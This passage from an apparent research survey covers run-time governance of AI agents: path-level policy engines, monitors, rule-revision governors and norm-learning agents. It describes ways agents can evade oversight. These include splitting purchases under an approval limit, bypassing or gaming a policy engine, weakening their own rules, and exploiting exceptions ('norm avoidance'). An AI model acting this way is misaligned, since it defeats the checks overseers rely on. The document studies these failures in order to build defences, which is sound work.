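The main example is an agent that may read a database and may send external email. Each action is harmless by itself, but reading confidential data and then sending an email could leak the data. A rule based only on the agent and the type of action must either always allow external email or always forbid it, while a rule about paths can allow it until the agent has read the data. In LTL, such a rule could be G(read → G¬send).

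One agent's path is sometimes not enough to show that a duty may have been breached. Suppose a bank must maintain an information barrier between its advisers and traders. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Both agents act within their own permissions, and only the shared record Σ shows that information may have crossed the barrier.

Like AgenticRei, the proposed policy engine would intercept steps from outside the agent. It would combine the policies into one score,

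v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…(1 − πₙ),

and then let the step proceed, pause it for a person's approval, or block it. For policy values of 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 0.6. This is the probability of at least one violation only if the violations are independent. Two copies of the same policy, each with a value of 0.5, would give 0.75, although the true probability is still 0.5.

The organisation aims to get as much useful work done as possible while keeping expected violations within a budget. But the budget counts only the score at the last step of each task. Suppose the engine lets an agent email confidential data to an outsider, and the agent then finishes by saving a local file. The data policy gives the email a high score and the final step a score of 0, so under that policy the leak uses none of the budget. A violation marker that stayed true until the end of the task would correct this.

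Such policies also apply only to steps that an agent proposes. If an agent misses a deadline by doing nothing, it proposes no step, so the engine has nothing to evaluate. Enforcing the 72-hour duty would require a timer as well.

The email example proves that some rules must refer to the path, so that argument doesn't need an experiment. Nobody has tested how well such an engine would work. The paper describes a product from Kyvvu, a company where two of its authors work, but reports no results. The product's scores indicate how serious a concern is, and nobody has compared them with actual rates of violation. The paper also leaves open how to stop an agent from writing code that bypasses the engine, or from learning to keep each step's score low while still achieving a forbidden result.

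### Which duties belong at run time?

Kaptein and colleagues treat run-time evaluation as the general form of governance, with access control as a special case. *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) gives run-time evaluation a smaller role. Standards from bodies such as ISO and the US institute NIST mostly describe how an organisation should manage risk, and Koch argues that nobody can turn them directly into checks on an agent's actions.

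Koch first rewrites each requirement as a list of seven items: who acts, the kind of action, what it affects, the condition, the decision (allow, deny, escalate, log or rewrite), the evidence to keep, and the person accountable. Koch then decides whether the requirement suits a runtime check. It does if the check has to come before the harm, a computer can observe the relevant facts in advance, and the rule is precise and needs little judgment. It also helps if mistakes are hard to undo and the evidence is clear. Other requirements belong in the system's design, in later audits or with a human reviewer. Koch applies the method to an agent that buys supplies for a company.

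| Requirement | Suitability for a runtime check | Where Koch places it |
|---|---|---|
| order only from approved vendors | high | restricted vendor directory, and a check before each order |
| get human approval above €5,000 | high | approval step before the purchase |
| use only the systems the task needs | high to medium | limited credentials, and authorisation of each tool |
| rank suppliers fairly, explainably and contestably | low | design of the ranking, audits and human review |
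| make every change attributable and replayable | medium to high | logging at run time, with storage and replay afterwards |

The approval rule shows how the two proposals complement each other. If the agent splits a €6,000 order into two orders of €3,000, each passes a check on single purchases, but a policy that adds up earlier orders would catch the split. However, a policy engine could not determine whether a ranking of suppliers is fair, even with full information about the path. Koch is right to leave that question to people, and the COMPAS formulas show how easily formalising fairness can go wrong.

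Koch did not test the method on a working agent and relied on public summaries of the ISO standards, so the table illustrates how to sort requirements but is not evidence that the resulting checks work. It is still useful for the 72-hour duty, whose parts belong in different places. A computer can run the clock and store the time of the report, but a person has to decide when the clock starts, because that depends on judging whether a model's deception "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". None of Koch's five decisions means "require this action", and the closest is to escalate. For example, a developer could have the system alert the accountable person if 48 hours pass without a report.

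## Systems that learn and rules that are revised

Every verdict so far holds for one fixed model. If a system keeps learning, or its operator amends its rules, the model may be out of date by the time anyone relies on a verdict. The amount of work to repeat depends on what has changed and on which view of obligation was used to reach the verdict.

### Four kinds of change

In the update example, the probability of a sound update can change, retraining can change how the system chooses among the same actions, the system can gain a new action, or the operator can rewrite the rules. The table shows whether earlier verdicts about what the system ought to do still hold after each change.

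| View | Probabilities shift | Policy retrained | New action | Rules rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best futures, ranked by value | yes | yes | yes, unless it opens a history at least as good as the best | yes, if the values stay the same |
| Marked violations | yes | yes | bans survive, but other actions may now comply with them | no |
| Dominance ought | yes | yes | not always | yes, if the values stay the same |
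| Expected ought | not always | yes, if the calculation assumes good later choices | not always | yes, if the values and limits stay the same |
| Explicit rules | yes | yes | yes, if the rules classify the new action | not always |

Only the expected ought uses probabilities. If the chance of a sound update falls from 0.97 to 0.9, a system that limits the probability of an outage to 0.05 must switch from deploying to testing. The verdicts of the other oughts stay the same, which is convenient when the probabilities drift slightly but troubling when faults go from rare to almost certain. Those verdicts can change when a probability rises from zero, because this adds a history to the tree. If tests begin to miss faults, for example, testing no longer rules out an outage.

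Retraining does not change the tree, so the system's obligations stay the same, though they can change if calculating them involves predicting the system's later conduct. When p is between 0.5 and 5/9, for example, retraining that makes the system stay silent after outages changes the duty from deploying to testing. Even when the obligations stay the same, earlier evidence that the system meets them no longer counts. Makarova and Abbas's method, constrained policy improvement, aims to keep the policy within a limit while it changes, but the method requires a known MDP.

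### Adding a trial on a few machines

Now suppose the system gains a third action at m0, installing the update today on a few live machines. If the update is faulty, the system catches the fault at once and there is no outage.

| | Update sound | Update faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy | 10 | 1 or 0 |
| Test | 6 | 5 |
| Trial | 8 | 7 |

The trial dominates testing because it is better whether or not the update is sound. It does not dominate deploying, which is better when the update is sound. The undominated actions are therefore deploying and the trial. Both put the update on live machines today, so under the dominance ought, the system now ought to ensure that this happens. It had no such duty before, because testing was undominated and kept the update off live machines. The duty arose without any change to the rules or to the value of any existing history.

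Dominance compares actions in pairs, so a new action can never rescue one that another action already dominates. With finitely many actions, this leaves three possibilities:

- If an existing action dominates the new one, every duty stays the same.
- If the new action is undominated but dominates nothing, duties can disappear but none can appear, because one more action now has to guarantee each result.
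- If the new action is undominated and dominates an action that was undominated before, duties can both appear and disappear.

The new duty is a poor instruction, because the system also fulfils it on h3, where it deploys a faulty update and conceals the outage. The duty also depends on the assumption that a trial reveals every fault. If some faults appear only after the update has spread from the trial machines to all the others, a trial is worth 1 when such a fault is present, while a test would find the fault and be worth 5. The trial then no longer dominates testing, and the system no longer has the duty.

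Ranking histories by value still requires the system to deploy, since h1 is still the best history. The trial has an expected value of 7 + p, which is always higher than that of testing and is lower than that of deploying only when p is above 0.75. Maximizing expected value therefore now requires the trial instead of deployment when p is between 0.5 and 0.75. The trial also reduces the expected value lost by keeping to the limit on outages, from 3.2 to 1.2 at p = 0.9.

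A fixed ban on outages has the same content before and after the change, but someone has to check the new action against it. The trial passes because neither of its histories contains an outage. Testing used to be the only way to guarantee no outage, but now the trial does too. An operator who had rewritten the ban as "always test" would have turned a consequence of the old model into a permanent rule.

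An explicit rule can leave unclear which actions it covers. Under the rule "test every update before deploying it", a trial might count as a test or as a deployment. Rules that settle such questions are called constitutive norms and have the form "x counts as y". *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* gives the example of a ban on proceeding at a red light, with permission to turn right if it is safe. Without the additional norm that turning right counts as proceeding, a machine cannot treat the permission as an exception to the ban. Similarly, until the operator adds such a norm for trials, a rule engine cannot determine whether the testing rule applies to them.

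### Duties that are pending when the rules change

Suppose an outage occurs while the rules require a notice at the next step, and the operator then extends the deadline to three steps. If the system sends its notice at the second step, whether it has broken a rule depends on which version of the rule applies.

Lanotte (2026), in *Protected Cores Are Not Enough*, adopts the principle that the version in force when a duty arises governs that duty until it is resolved. The late notice is therefore a violation, and the longer deadline applies only to later outages. Lanotte compares this with applying whichever version is in force when the response is evaluated, under which two runs with the same events can receive different verdicts because the rules changed in only one of them. The probability of meeting a duty would then depend on how often someone revises the rules as well as on how the system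 behaves.

The principle protects people from retroactive changes to their duties, but it doesn't cover permissions. Waldner and colleagues show this in their simulation of a robot that pushes a cube across a grid. In 400 runs, they added a rule at the third step that required the cube to return to its starting cell, and they reset the sign that could permit it to enter the centre. The cube was in the centre in 152 runs, and had been there with permission in 112 of them. The change made its position illegal at once. A duty to leave the cell then applied, and the robot moved the cube to a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 runs. An operator who withdraws a permission therefore also needs to specify what a system already using that permission must do.

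### When an AI system proposes the new rules

Lanotte mainly studies a monitor with rules that an AI component may propose to revise. Each rule requires that at least a given proportion of triggers get a response within a set time. For example, staff might have to respond to 90% of a hospital's oxygen alarms within one to three time units. The danger is that a learning system could eliminate violations by weakening the rule.

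The first safeguard is a protected core. The designer specifies triggers that must always activate the rule and a response that the rule must always require. A revision may change the rest of the trigger or the rest of the response, but not both, and may change the time window and required success rate within a fixed range. Lanotte proves that the core remains intact after any sequence of such revisions.

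Protecting the rule's wording is not enough, because the protected cases can still go wrong. Suppose 1% of alarms are critical, and staff miss all of these but respond to all the others. The overall success rate is 99%, well above the required 90%. Lanotte calls this masked core failure.

The remedy is to test the protected cases separately. Once the AI component has proposed a revision and a program called the governor has selected it, the governor monitors the proposed rule alongside the current one and counts only cases that arise after the selection. The proposed rule takes effect when a cautious estimate of its success rate reaches the threshold both overall and for the protected cases. After q cases with an observed success rate r, the estimate is

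r − √(ln(π²q²/6δ) / 2q), or zero if this is negative,

where δ is the permitted probability of error. The q² in the formula allows the governor to check the result after every case without exceeding that probability.

With a threshold of 0.9 and δ = 0.0125, the separate test requires 928 protected cases even if every one succeeds. If only 1% of cases are protected, the governor has to wait for about 92,800 cases in total.

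Lanotte tested the method on simulated data, with a proposer trained to predict overall success that never saw the success rate for protected cases:

| Simulation | Overall test only | Overall and protected tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1%, 3% or 5% of cases protected, all of them failing | accepted in 200 of 200 runs each | never accepted |
| 7% protected, all of them failing | accepted in 167 of 200 | never accepted |
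| 20% protected, 88% of them succeeding | accepted in 100 of 100 | never accepted |
| 20% protected, 92% succeeding | accepted in 100 of 100 | never accepted |
| 20% protected, 95% succeeding | accepted in 100 of 100 | accepted in 100 of 100 |
| Repeated revisions while protected success falls from 99% to 55% | accepted a revision while protected success was below 90% in 27 of 100 runs | never did so |

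In the fourth row, the success rate of 92% meets the 90% requirement, but 150,000 events did not give the cautious governor enough evidence to confirm this. In a further simulation of 30,000 oxygen alarms, the proposer suggested extending the response window from three time units to eight. Staff met the longer deadline for 95.3% of all alarms but only 60.8% of critical ones. The overall test accepted the change after 3,321 alarms, but the combined test never accepted it.

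Lanotte also proves a bound for the system's whole lifetime. With probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is now the total error budget, no revision ever takes effect when the average probability of success in the cases used to test it was below a required threshold. The theorem assumes that:

- the governor selects at most one proposal for each version of the rules, and fixes it before seeing any of the evidence for it;
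- each proposal receives a share of the error budget at that point, and the shares add up to no more than δ;
- both protected cases and cases in general keep occurring.

The theorem does not require the proposer to be competent or honest, cases to be independent, or success rates to be stable. However, because each version allows only one proposal, a proposal that never passes blocks every later revision. The bound applies only to the cases used in the test. Two processes can produce identical observations until a rule takes effect and then behave differently, so conclusions about later cases require the further assumption that conditions remain stable.

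A success rate is good evidence that a rule describes how a process normally runs, but a doubtful test of a duty. If an operator shortened the deadline for notices because the system was often late, the governor might never activate the new rule, since the system would often break it, whereas a more lenient rule would be easier to certify. Lanotte's revisions can move the deadline and the required success rate in either direction within the permitted range, so a series of them could relax a duty to the minimum the designer allows. For duties, the test is better for finding out whether a system can meet a proposed rule than for deciding whether the rule should apply.

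### Teaching norms to a learning agent

Revising a rule changes what a system ought to do, but the system's behaviour changes only if the new rule affects whatever controls its choices. Researchers have tried applying norms when an agent acts, when it learns and when it plans.

The normative supervisor, which Neufeld and others introduced in 2021, applies norms when the agent acts, by removing non-compliant actions. If every action breaks a norm, it scores the actions and allows only those that violate the norms least. It does not need a model of which state follows which, only a function that lists the facts true in each state. An amended rule therefore affects the next decision. But the supervisor does not look ahead, so it can allow a compliant action that makes a later violation unavoidable.

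Applying norms during learning can supply that foresight. In *Foundations for Restraining Bolts*, De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues (2018) borrowed the "restraining bolt" from science fiction. An authority writes requirements in a temporal logic for finite runs, using features of the world that the agent may not track. The agent then learns its task while conforming to these requirements as far as possible.

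In *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan (2024) adapted the method to penalise violations instead of rewarding compliance. Their case studies cover contrary-to-duty obligations, exceptions and duties that depend on time. In a later paper, *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, they acknowledge that designers had to tune the penalties by trial and error and retrain the agent after any change to the norms. They address the tuning problem by treating each norm as a separate objective, which makes it easier to give one norm priority over another.

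*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* uses the supervisor to train the agent. The agent receives a punishment whenever a theorem prover derives that its chosen action was forbidden. The test was a version of Pac-Man in which eating ghosts scores points but breaks the norms. Adding the punishments to the score led to the same optimal policy as giving compliance strict priority over the score.

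*What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) develops this approach for norms whose exceptions are in dispute. The design represents each stakeholder, such as a taxi company or the police, by a set of rules that generate arguments. For example, the company argues that taxis may stop on the road, and the police reply that there is a parking space nearby. A program works out which arguments survive and therefore whether the norm applies. The agent learns to estimate the future violations and future reward of each action. Among the actions with the fewest expected violations, it chooses the one with the highest expected reward.

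Alcaraz tested the design on a simulated taxi in a ten-by-ten grid, with norms against driving on the pavement, speeding and stopping on the road. After two million learning steps, which took about ten minutes, the taxi earned 77 of a possible 79 points without violating a norm. In another version, the speeding norm sometimes applied despite an exception that would normally have lifted it, and the taxi learned to comply then too. This shows that an agent can handle a change that occurs during its training, but not that it could follow a new norm introduced afterwards. Alcaraz proposes removing the stakeholders' rules from the deployed system to protect their private information, so an amendment would have no effect until someone retrained the agent.

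The planner of Waldner and colleagues applies the current rules to predicted positions, so its rules can be amended quickly and it still has some foresight. It can either forbid violations or penalise them. When it discarded illegal pushes, the cube reached its goal in 66.2% of runs and stayed out of the centre cell in 65.5%. When it instead penalised each violation as much as losing half a cell of progress, the cube reached its goal in 95.8% of runs but stayed out of the centre in only 44.8%. Without rules, the figures were 99.8% and 11.3%.

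### Agents that create their own exceptions

One of Alcaraz's taxis learned to exploit an exception. The speeding norm did not apply to a taxi that was late with a passenger, and this version of the simulation had no penalty for the time before a pickup. The taxi therefore waited until the evening, when it would count as late, and then drove fast without breaking any norm.

Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. If its rules allow it to skip testing in an emergency, the update system could do the same by holding back routine updates until an emergency arises. Under the views based on rules or violation markers, this would not be wrong, since every step is either permitted or unmarked. Detecting the problem requires a theory that includes how the exception came about.

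Alcaraz's definition holds an agent responsible for an exception if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than another available action would have. The simplest remedy, called Lex, ranks three aims in order:

1. minimise violations;
2. minimise departures from norms that the agent itself caused to lapse;
3. maximise reward.

Alcaraz compared this remedy and two extensions in six small test cases. An agent that only maximised reward behaved correctly in one case, and Lex did so in four. Lex fails, for example, when an obstacle that the agent did not cause blocks the road. The obstacle makes it permissible to drive on the pavement, even though there is a legal detour. The first extension takes the detour and succeeds in five cases.

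In the remaining case, a household shares energy with its neighbours, which as a side effect permits it to buy cheap energy for itself. The second extension allows this because the household had a legitimate reason to share, so the extension succeeds in all six cases. Alcaraz concedes that others may disagree about the right answer in this case.

The results show that the distinction can be programmed, but the test cases have only a few states and no chance events. Both extensions also need a designer to label the agent's legitimate goals. Alcaraz does not prove that an agent in a larger environment will avoid such behaviour.

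### Where would the model come from?

Proving what a system may do in all its possible futures requires a model of those futures. For an agent driven by a language model, nobody has a complete list of states and the transitions between them. Its next step can depend on everything in its conversation so far, and its tools act on websites, databases and people whose responses no designer can list in advance.

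A designer could write a simplified model by hand, as Shea-Blymyer and Abbas did for the highway controller. A proof about that model would apply to the agent only if the model included every relevant action and outcome. If the agent gained a tool for running trials, a model with only deployment and testing would omit the new branch. Records of past runs also have gaps. If the update system has never deployed a faulty update, its records contain no information about what it would do after an outage.

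Another option is to learn the model from data. In Waldner and colleagues' experiment, the learned model's predictions of the cube's position were off by an average of 3.1 cm, and each cell was 13.3 cm wide. But the largest 1% of errors were 19 cm or more, enough to place the predicted position in the wrong cell. Average accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a system will comply with a safety rule when rare errors cause the violations.

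### What a monitor can replace

A run-time monitor evaluates the path the system has taken, so it doesn't need a list of possible futures. Path-level policies for language-model agents work this way. The table compares what a monitor can establish with what requires a model.

| Question about the update system | What a monitor can establish | What a model adds |
|---|---|---|
| Did it notify its operator on time? | the answer, as soon as the deadline passes | nothing, if the record is reliable |
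| Will it always notify its operator? | only that it has done so up to now | whether it does so on every path |
| Could it have avoided the outage? | which action it took | what its other actions would have allowed |
| Can it still reach a safe state? | only whether it has reached one | whether a path to one remains open |
| Is the chance of an outage at most 0.05? | an estimate, if conditions stay the same | the probability, if the model's figures are right |

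When every time limit in a rule is finite, the monitor's verdict on a particular case is final after a certain point. For a duty to respond within eight time units, the verdict is final eight units after the trigger if the monitor can recognise the trigger and the response immediately. Without a deadline, the verdict becomes final only if the system fulfils the duty.

Several views of obligation depend on facts that even a perfect record of the path omits. On h1, the system deploys a sound update and the monitor detects no outage. The monitor cannot determine from this path that deploying left an outage possible, or that testing would have prevented one. The dominance ought and the expected ought compare the chosen action with the alternatives, so the path alone does not show whether the system chose as it ought to have.

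Statistics can fill part of the gap. If the chance of an outage were more than 0.05 for each deployment, a run of 59 deployments without an outage would have a probability below 0.05. This reasoning assumes that the deployments are independent and the probability does not change, which is doubtful if someone retrains the system in the meantime. Collecting the evidence this way also means taking the risk that the limit is supposed to control. Tests or trials could provide it more safely, since they do not cause outages but still reveal how often updates are faulty.

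A monitor that can block steps gives stronger guarantees than a monitor that only reports them. Suppose the system can deploy only through a gate that checks for a successful test. Then no future path contains an untested deployment, whatever policy the system learns, even after retraining. This guarantee requires no model of how the system makes its choices, but it fails if the system gains a tool that installs updates on a few machines without passing through the gate. The gate also cannot block an outage directly, since an outage is not a step that the system proposes. To prevent outages, the operator has to know which actions can cause them, which requires at least a small model of what can happen next.
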